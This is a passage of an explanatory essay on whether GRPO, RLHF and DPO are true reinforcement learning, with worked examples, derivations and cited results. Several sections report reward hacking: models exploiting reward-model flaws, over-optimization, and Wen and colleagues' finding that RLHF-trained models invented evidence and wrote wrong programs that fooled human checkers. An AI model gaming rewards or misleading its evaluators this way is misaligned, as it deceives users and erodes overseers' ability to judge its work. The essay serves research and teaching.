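On GSM8K, all the methods perform about equally well, including training only on wrong answers. Lowering the probability of wrong answers can help only if the model already gives right answers some probability and they gain what the wrong ones lose. The small model's score of 0.07% before training probably means that it rarely gave its answer in the expected format, so part of the gain may have little to do with arithmetic. Results are similar for larger models. Qwen3-8B reaches 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with the equal-weight version.

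The Countdown results support the claim of equivalence less well. For the larger model, GRPO is 5.5 points ahead of the equal-weight version and almost 18 points ahead of training on correct answers alone. With about 1,000 test problems, the sampling error on each score is roughly 1.5 points, so luck in the choice of problems doesn't easily explain either gap. The methods also differ in the opposite direction, which shouldn't happen if they are the same procedure. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 40.8% to 34.0% on a separate set of 500 harder maths problems under GRPO, but rose to 49.4% under the equal-weight version.

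The derivation also offers an explanation for why answers get longer during training, which DeepSeek had presented as a sign of deeper reasoning. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length, so a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 is penalized 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only 0.0025 per token if it has 400. GRPO therefore penalizes long wrong answers less per token and reinforces short correct answers more. When Samineni and colleagues tracked answer lengths on Countdown, the growth came mainly from wrong answers. It appeared under both GRPO and the equal-weight version, but not when they trained only on correct answers.

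The division by length can't fully explain why answers get longer, though. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran GRPO with a variant of the loss that weights every token equally, regardless of answer length. The models still wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often than before training.

### Why the reduction doesn't remove the RL

The algebra is correct, but it applies to almost any use of a policy gradient. Suppose a program learns an Atari game with REINFORCE. It plays a game to the end, and the update is the gradient of the log-probability of its own moves, multiplied by the return. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, this is "SFT on the games it won", and subtracting a baseline adds "with reversed signs on the games it lost". The game's physics drops out of the gradient, just as the search engine's replies did. If this resemblance were enough to make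 a method supervised learning, REINFORCE itself would not be RL.

One can equally read filtered fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes it as a special case of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0.

The two structural assumptions aren't unique to language models either. Go also has known, deterministic transitions and a reward only at the end. (Unlike in text, different orders of moves in Go can lead to the same position, which value-based methods can exploit.) REINFORCE spreads the outcome evenly over all actions in any task with a single final reward. This is a crude way to assign credit, and PPO's value model is meant to improve on it. PPO did no better than GRPO on GSM8K, which suggests that finer credit assignment helps little on short maths problems, but tasks with hundreds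 of steps may be different.

Negative weights are another problem for the label "SFT". Ordinary SFT has a natural end point, where the model's probabilities match the data, but lowering the log-probability of a wrong answer has none, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The procedure only makes sense with fresh samples, in which a wrong answer stops appearing once the model stops producing it. Clipping also helps limit the size of each update. The equal-weight version keeps the fresh samples, the clipping, the negative weights, and the rule that skips prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, so it is GRPO with different constants. Its good results suggest that GRPO's way of computing the constants often matters little, not that GRPO is imitation.

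Samineni and colleagues are more convincing when they attribute the method's value to sampling and filtering by outcome, rather than to credit assignment over time. But under the broad definition of RL, which requires trial and error with evaluative feedback, sampling and scoring are what make the method RL.

### A scale from RL to maximum likelihood

Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly how the objectives of RL and supervised learning are related. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. RL with rewards of 1 and 0 maximizes p, averaged over prompts, whereas supervised learning would maximize log p, the log-likelihood of a correct answer. Their gradients, ∇p and ∇p/p, point in the same direction for any single prompt, but the supervised gradient gives far more weight to prompts the model rarely answers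 correctly.

Tajwar and colleagues prove that the likelihood gradient equals the average of ∇ log π over successful attempts only. That is filtered fine-tuning with equal weight for every prompt. They also expand log p into a series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The quantity (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k independent attempts all fail. Ordinary RL keeps only the k = 1 term, while MaxRL keeps as many terms as there are samples per prompt. This takes only a small change to the code. MaxRL divides the sum over successful attempts by the number of successes, rather than by the number of all attempts as REINFORCE does.

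If only C counts as correct in the three-answer example, then p = 0.01. The table compares this prompt with one the model solves half the time, giving the factor that multiplies ∇p under each method.

| Method | Factor at p = 0.5 | Factor at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| MaxRL, 8 samples | 2 | 7.7 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 128 samples | 2 | 72 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2 | 100 |

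So GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, lies between the two objectives. The weighting can determine whether training works at all. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet, where they could compute the exact likelihood for comparison, and gave a reward of 1 for the right label. REINFORCE made hardly any progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, because a classifier that at first guesses among a thousand labels is almost never right. With enough guesses, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training.

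The likelihood here is the probability that the model gets the answer right by any route, and the model still has to find a route by trial and error, without demonstrations.

### Do successes alone suffice?

If GRPO's gains come from sampling and filtering, repeated SFT on a model's own correct answers should match GRPO. In informal reports, the SFT does worse. Experimental results from 2025 and 2026 conflict, but the differences follow a fairly regular pattern.

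Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found almost no gap between GRPO and training only on correct answers. They drew prompts from about 860,000 maths problems, sampled four answers to each from the current model, trained on the correct ones, and repeated. With PPO-style clipping added, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three maths benchmarks from 23.6% to 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO. Plain REINFORCE reached 53.9%. It trailed GRPO mainly because it also trained on prompts where every answer was wrong, which GRPO skips. Training only on correct answers improved the model faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds. But the variety of the model's answers shrank quickly, it then explored little, and GRPO eventually moved ahead.

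Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, reach a different conclusion and call negative feedback "essential". They trained three small models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, once with normal GRPO and once with all negative advantages set to zero. The smallest, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, started at 41.5% on GSM8K. It rose to 50.9% with GRPO and fell to 35.6% without the negative advantages. The other two models lost only 0.4 and 1.7 points without them, so the results support "essential" for only one of the three models.

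There is a mathematical reason to expect small gaps between training on successes alone and training on successes and failures together. For any one prompt, the two gradients point in the same direction when averaged over many fresh samples. Including failures reduces the noise and changes how much each prompt counts, which should matter less when batches are large and prompts plentiful, as they were for Xiong and colleagues.

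Chaudhry tried to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data, and committed to hypotheses and a success criterion before training. The task was to apply a chain of filters and operations to a range of whole numbers, with one whole number as the answer. GRPO and filtered fine-tuning trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same 100 or fewer prompts. Filtered fine-tuning drew all its samples from the base model at the start. Chaudhry searched over nine settings for filtered fine-tuning on each set of prompts, but used a GRPO recipe from earlier work without tuning it, so a badly tuned baseline is unlikely to explain the result.

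On new problems of the same kind, GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than filtered fine-tuning with each of three sets of training prompts, although Chaudhry added two of these comparisons after seeing the test results. On problems with more steps and wider ranges, GRPO led by 3 to 8 points, but so many of its answers hit the length limit that Chaudhry draws no conclusion from these results. After training on the 73 prompts that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% and filtered fine-tuning 66.9%, no better than the model's 67.3% before training. Chaudhry had predicted that restricting filtered fine-tuning to such prompts would close most of the gap with GRPO, which learns only from prompts with mixed results, but it closed none of it. Three rounds of filtered fine-tuning, with the later rounds sampling from the latest model, raised its score to 70.1%, which closed about 30%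 of the gap.

| Study | Model | How often the successes-only method drew samples | GRPO | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | every round | 56.3 | 56.1 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | every round | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | every round | 50.9 | 35.6 |
| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | every round | 71.4 | 53.6 |
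| Chaudhry | Qwen3-4B | three times | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| Chaudhry | Qwen3-4B | once | 77.8 | 66.9 |

Old samples may be a large part of the problem in Chaudhry's experiment, but Chaudhry didn't test filtered fine-tuning with samples refreshed as often as GRPO's, which were refreshed 300 times. Prompt weighting may also contribute. Filtered fine-tuning kept every correct answer, so its training data favored easy prompts, which yield more of them. In the set of mixed difficulty, a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of 7,961 training answers, and GRPO gained most on hard problems. Chaudhry suggests a small test of this explanation, capping the number of answers per prompt, but lacked the budget to run it. The evidence is also limited to one synthetic task with three runs per method, and moving a model to a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points, not much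 less than the 3.2 points gained from the extra rounds.

The claim that SFT on a model's own successes does worse seems right when sampling happens only once or a few times. When the model is sampled afresh in every round, the results are mixed, and the method is hardly distinguishable from a policy gradient anyway.

### How RLHF scores

The answers depend on both the criterion and the training method, so the table lists standard RLHF separately from the two methods most similar to it. The answers in the last column apply to RL on the model's own attempts, which the training stage in *WebResearcher* does not use.

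| Criterion | RLHF with PPO | RLVR with GRPO | RL with tools over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online data | Yes, fresh answers in every batch | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback is a score | Yes, from the reward model | Yes, from the checker | Yes |
| Delayed reward | Yes if tokens are the actions, no if the answer is | Same as RLHF | Yes |
| Credit by state | Yes, through the value model | No, every token gets the same | Depends on the algorithm |
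| New information from outside | Only between rounds of labelling | Yes, the checker's verdicts | Yes, verdicts and tool outputs |
| Converges to the single best policy | No, because of the KL penalty | Only without a KL penalty | Only without a KL penalty |

RLHF easily meets the broad definition. Whether it meets the narrow one, which also requires delayed consequences, depends on whether we treat each token or the whole answer as the action. Both descriptions are correct, so no experiment will settle which to use.

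The last row matters more in practice. With a KL penalty, even unlimited exploration doesn't lead to the answer with the highest reward. As Chaudhari and colleagues note, training then converges to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

In the three-answer example with β = 0.25, this gives C a probability of 7.5% and leaves A with 91%. With β = 0.1, C gets 62%. So an RLHF run can find the pairing trick, score it correctly, finish training as intended, and still produce a model that adds the numbers one after another about nine times out of ten.

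## Does a reward learned from human preferences count?

In the three-answer example, the rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 were simply given. In RLHF, the rewards come from a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and the predictions can be wrong. Some critics think this matters more than the choice of algorithm or the number of steps in the task.

### AlphaGo with human judges

Karpathy's post *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) contains the best-known version of the objection. He imagines training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with RLHF instead of rewarding it for wins. Labellers would look at two board positions and pick the one they liked better. A reward model would learn to predict their choices from perhaps 100,000 comparisons, and RL would then train the program to reach positions the reward model scores highly.

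Karpathy gives two reasons why this would not have produced anything interesting. First, the labellers' impression of a position, which he calls a "vibe check", is a poor substitute for winning the game. Second, and much worse in his view, the optimizer would soon find bad positions that are unlike any the labellers had judged but that the reward model happens to rate highly. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

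He says the same thing happens with language models. An assistant may start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model, for no good reason, gives this a high score. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but further training then produces other bad answers that score highly, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. AlphaGo's training had no such limit, because nobody can game the rule that decides who won.

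Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has made part of Karpathy's 2024 post out of date. In it, he called RLHF the last major stage of training and wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated production-grade "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain. Reasoning models now depend heavily on RL with checkable answers. In his review of 2025, excerpted by Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy credits verifiable rewards with strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. His 2024 examples of tasks without an objective reward were summarizing an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a software installation, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. A program can check the Java rewrite by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Tests like this don't settle whether a joke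 is funny, so his doubt about open domains is still reasonable.

Karpathy also had reservations about verifiable rewards. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training*, he later called RL's reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game. He still rated RL fine-tuning above supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and expected its use to grow. Because his complaint by then covered reward functions in general, it is a weak reason for excluding RLHF in particular.

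### Judging before or after the consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) draws a finer distinction between *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's consequences, and "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates the action without seeing those consequences. A health assistant's grounded reward might combine the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language-teaching assistant's could use exam results.

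People can give grounded rewards when they judge the result of an action, as when someone eats a cake and reports that it was tasty. An expert who approves of the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake. Similarly, if a model is asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, a labeller prejudges the answer by approving it because the reasoning is convincing, instead of checking the result as a program would by comparing the total with 5,050. Standard RLHF uses prejudgement because labellers usually compare answers that nobody has acted on.

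Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human raters' judgments puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They see a related danger in training on human reasoning. A system trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on those of 300 years ago might have used Newtonian terms. People needed experiments to move beyond each of these ways of thinking.

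The argument supports the view that systems trained this way are limited to what raters can *recognize* as good. Silver and Sutton make the stronger claim that such systems cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. In the three-answer example, nobody has ever written down the pairing trick, but a labeller who sees it for the first time can verify it in a minute, so her approval would reward something new to her. The limit does apply to strategies whose merits show only after months of use, or that look like mistakes until the end of the game.

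Silver and Sutton do not deny that RLHF is RL either. They call this family of methods "human-centric RL", and they define an RL algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. They complain that RLHF did without much of what made RL powerful. Pretraining on human text, they say, reduced the need for exploration, and human experts replaced value functions, which estimate future reward. RLHF with PPO does train a value model, but that model predicts the reward model's score for the finished answer, so its estimates extend no further into the future than the labellers' judgments.

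Their own proposal keeps a role for human feedback. If a user asked for help getting fitter, for example, a neural network would turn heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's reported satisfaction would adjust that network over time. A small amount of human judgement would therefore guide a large amount of learning from measured results. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticizes the proposal in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He notes there that both he and they are discussing future systems, in which RL is far more central than in reasoning models like OpenAI's o3.

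Sutton has since been harsher about language models themselves. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he argued that they learn to mimic people instead of working out what to do, and that predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it doesn't aim to change anything in the world. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he again called having a goal a central part of intelligence. That interview is about why AI models stop learning, and the criticism applies to any model whose weights stay fixed after training, including one trained with RLVR.

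Sutton's remarks about mimicry fit pretraining and SFT well, because the training text reveals the correct token after every prediction, so the model never has to try alternatives to find out which is best. This is true even if one describes next-token prediction as RL with one-token episodes and a reward for predicting well. The remarks fit RLHF less well, since its rollouts receive a score, and a model can raise that score with answers nobody gave it to copy.

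### How long a reward model remains useful

Measurements already supported Karpathy's claim that developers must stop early when he made it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training continues for too long. Tracking real quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they replaced the human judges with a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

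They did this in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. This is called *over-optimization*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

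$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets how strongly the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it down. Each method has its own values of α and β. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = α/2β = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. The RL curve bends down more gently because log d grows more slowly than d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

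Gao and colleagues' explanation of the curves quite closely matches Karpathy's two reasons. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy score would then be real and half would be luck, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Since it does fall, this kind of noise can't be the full explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which holds for the answers it was trained on but not for the very long ones that the optimizer eventually produces.

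RL moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same benefit, but at equal proxy scores the two looked similar, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak. Best-of-n over-optimizes too, even though it changes no weights. Over-optimization therefore comes from selecting hard on an imperfect score, whatever the method, so its presence in RLHF can't show that RLHF isn't RL.

The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its gold model could miss some of the same flaws as the proxies. The experiment also leaves out a second gap, between what labellers choose and what they want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes later studies that found the same rise and fall in direct methods, which train no separate reward model. It also cites findings that combining several reward models or marking down uncertain scores reduces the damage.

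Aouad and colleagues themselves asked how much further one can optimize with more comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. In their simplified theory, the gain in true reward over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A developer who raises K far beyond log(1 + 2pM) gets no additional guarantee of quality and risks over-optimization. The peak gold score in their experiments grew roughly in line with √log M as M rose from 600 to 300,000, a range over which √log M itself goes only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy, a fit to log M was almost as good, so the slow growth is better established than the exact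 formula. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates KL-penalized RL, but no actual RL training and no human labellers.

More comparisons therefore lengthen the useful part of an RLHF run, but with steeply diminishing returns. Developers can also collect new comparisons during training. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run of length d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score. Each doubling of k then adds the same amount, up to some limit they didn't determine.

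### What a wrong reward changes

Suppose the labellers in the three-answer example are in a hurry. B's faulty shortcut looks cleverer to them than A's long addition, and they have never seen C. The resulting reward model scores A at 0.5, B at 0.8 and the unfamiliar C at 0.4.

Without a KL penalty, RL now shifts all the probability to B, so the model always gives the wrong total and the true average reward falls from 0.46 to 0. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the model gives the wrong total two times out of three, and the true average reward falls to about 0.17. Imitation would have been better here. The model gives answer B 9% of the time before fine-tuning, but B makes up only 5% of the demonstrations, so a perfect imitator would make the mistake less often and raise the true average reward slightly, to 0.475. RL still works exactly as before, but it reaches a different answer because the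 numbers in the reward column are different.

Reward functions also fail in undisputed RL. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists an earlier case in which a program learning a boat game discovered that it could collect reward by circling and hitting the same target repeatedly. The reward was part of the game's software and involved no human preferences. People cite the case as a failure of the reward function, not as evidence that the program was imitating someone.

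### Teaching a backflip by comparison

Learning the reward from human comparisons, the step that critics object to, also predates chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. They wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognize the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it.

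The most famous example in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" is a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. Nobody had demonstrated the movement, and doing so by controlling the robot's joints by hand would have been very hard.

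The backflip training meets even the narrow definition of RL. Each push of the leg changes the robot's position and what can happen afterward, and a standard policy gradient method trained the policy. Only the reward came from human preferences. Anyone who says RLHF is not RL because its reward is learned would have to say the same about the backflip training.

In other tests the true reward existed but the learner never saw it. With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary RL on a set of simulated robot tasks. In the racing game Enduro, learning from human feedback beat comparable RL trained on the real score. A car driven at random rarely passes another, so the score gives little guidance at first, whereas the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing.

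The backflip did depend on having enough comparisons. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a retest with 350 labels, where the preference method produced only one backflip in eight seconds. Researchers also have to keep collecting comparisons during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, the reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The program then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless identical rallies.

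Karpathy accepts that judging an answer can be easier than writing one, and this is his favourite of the several reasons he sees why RLHF is useful. Imitation learning can't exploit this difference in the same way, because someone must first supply a good answer to imitate.

### Approval without accuracy

A model that learns to game its reward has learned something its demonstrators weren't trying to teach. Nobody writes "The the the the the the" as an example of a good answer, so imitating good answers wouldn't teach a model to produce it. Wen and colleagues studied a subtler case, in which the answers also fool the people who check them.

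Two models with 7 billion parameters each underwent SFT on human-written answers or reference programs, followed by RLHF with PPO. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Two reward models were tried for this task, a general one trained on preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena and another trained on human judgements of such arguments. In the other task, the model wrote programs. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

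Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students judged answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness had barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval had risen:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
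|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it could answer doesn't explain the increase. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them a little more. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the increase.

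After training, the models were better at appearing correct. In the reading task, they invented statistics and defended wrong answers with consistent arguments, whereas the earlier versions sometimes began by defending one option and ended up with the other. The trained models' wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a student wrote, even though training had not used those tests. The earlier versions' wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program fooled its judge while passing 26.8% of the full set of tests, and the earlier version's program passed 58.3% but did not fool its judge.

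This is good evidence that RLHF can produce behaviour that neither the demonstrators nor the developers intended, but weaker evidence that it creates entirely new behaviour. The models also invented evidence before RLHF, though less convincingly, so RLHF may have amplified and refined an existing tendency. The judges also worked under time pressure, and the models were small even by 2024 standards.

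Byrnes has proposed a thought experiment in which a version of AlphaZero never plays against itself and learns only from games against people hired online, from complete beginners to experts. Its reward is winning. It learns to exploit the weaknesses in its opponents' play, possibly with strange strategies that would never have occurred to them. These people shape everything it learns, but it doesn't imitate them, follow their advice or do what they want.

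If the players wanted to teach this program a habit, such as a cautious style, they would have to lose on purpose whenever it played cautiously. This would hardly work, because once the program was certain to win, they could no longer lose on purpose. They would also have to decide how badly to play after a half-cautious move, and a style extends over many moves. In RLHF, by contrast, the rater only has to choose the answer that shows more of what she wants.

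The paid players are part of the Go program's environment, and the rules of Go supply the reward. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. In RLHF, by contrast, the reward is people's approval. This lets raters steer the model directly, but only towards qualities they can see. When they can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the model can gain reward by exploiting their weaknesses, much as the Go program exploits the weaknesses of its hired opponents.

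## What preference training loses without a reinforcement learning step

Developers can also train on human comparisons without RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a classification loss to optimize, in theory, the same objective as RLHF. If DPO also produced equally good models, RL would be just one of several ways to optimize that objective, and it would matter much less whether RLHF counts as RL.

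### The best policy under a KL penalty

DPO rests on the formula for the policy to which RLHF converges under a KL penalty. The formula follows from RLHF's objective, which for a single prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since r(y) equals β log e^{r(y)/β}, the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

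The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper policy π*, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*. This table applies the formula to the three-answer example, with rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1:

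| Answer | Reference probability | Weight at β = 0.25 | Share | Weight at β = 0.1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 × e² = 6.65 | 91.3% | 0.90 × e⁵ = 133.6 | 37.7% |
| B | 0.09 | 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 | 1.2% | 0.09 × 1 = 0.09 | 0.03% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 × e⁴ = 0.55 | 7.5% | 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220.3 | 62.2% |

C overtakes A once β falls below about 0.11. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because the formula multiplies by the reference probability. Real language models give nearly every string some tiny probability, so in practice few answers are ruled out completely. But an answer as good as C with a reference probability of one in a billion would overtake A only at a β below about 0.024, and training would first have to sample it.

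### Reward as evidence

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence and then normalizes. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 90. At β = 0.1, the evidence multiplies these odds by e⁵, or about 148, so the posterior odds are 148 to 90, which is the 62 to 38 split in the table.

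Korbak and colleagues conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that without a KL penalty, RL would favour a single answer even with perfect exploration and a perfectly accurate reward. They also note that earlier studies of translation, summarization and code generation had found text becoming less fluent and less varied. The penalty changes the goal from finding the best answer to approximating a target distribution, π*. They also cite generative distributional control, which minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from π* to the model's distribution, π. This method isn't equivalent to RL but gets comparable results. They infer that RLHF works because it approximates a distribution, and that reward maximization contributes little.

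The argument that RLHF isn't RL because it is inference would also exclude *maximum-entropy RL*, a well-established branch of RL. Maximum-entropy RL adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and its optimal policy has the same exponential form. If the reference model gives N answers equal probability, the KL divergence from it is log N minus the policy's entropy, so the KL penalty is an entropy bonus up to a constant. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, describes the equivalence as a known result in the literature on control as inference, and Korbak and colleagues themselves trace their view to that framework.

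Korbak and colleagues also object that the objective counts as "expected reward" only if the KL penalty is included in the reward, which makes the reward depend on the policy's own probabilities. That is unusual for a reward, but the entropy bonus also depends on those probabilities. Their argument does refute the idea that RLHF optimizes for one best answer.

A real run may not end close to the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run once the model has drifted a certain distance. But stopping early can produce a policy quite different from π*. In the example, the posterior always gives C at least its original 1%, because no answer has a higher reward. A policy gradient run without a penalty first lowers C to about 0.6%, and a run stopped there would not match the posterior for any β.

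### From the formula to a classification loss

If the target has a known formula, there may be other ways to reach it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found one by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels:

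$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here y_c is again the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The last step is to put this difference into the loss that normally trains a reward model, with the language model π_θ in place of the unknown π*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

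The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the *implicit reward*. Before training it is zero for every answer, so the model predicts each preference with a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. At the optimum for β = 0.25, the implicit rewards are 0.50 for C, 0.00 for A and −0.50 for B, while the true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Each implicit reward is 0.50 below the true reward, an offset equal to β log Z, so the differences between answers match the differences in true reward exactly.

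Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the model ranks the pair badly, so a pair it already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to a human-written one 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time. In a test on film reviews with a known reward, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at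 every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

That last result should make us somewhat suspicious of the PPO runs. PPO was maximizing the same objective with the correct reward, so it must have done worse because it optimized less well. The only PPO model in the dialogue test was one that others had published. Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get it to beat the base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO.

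### A score for every token

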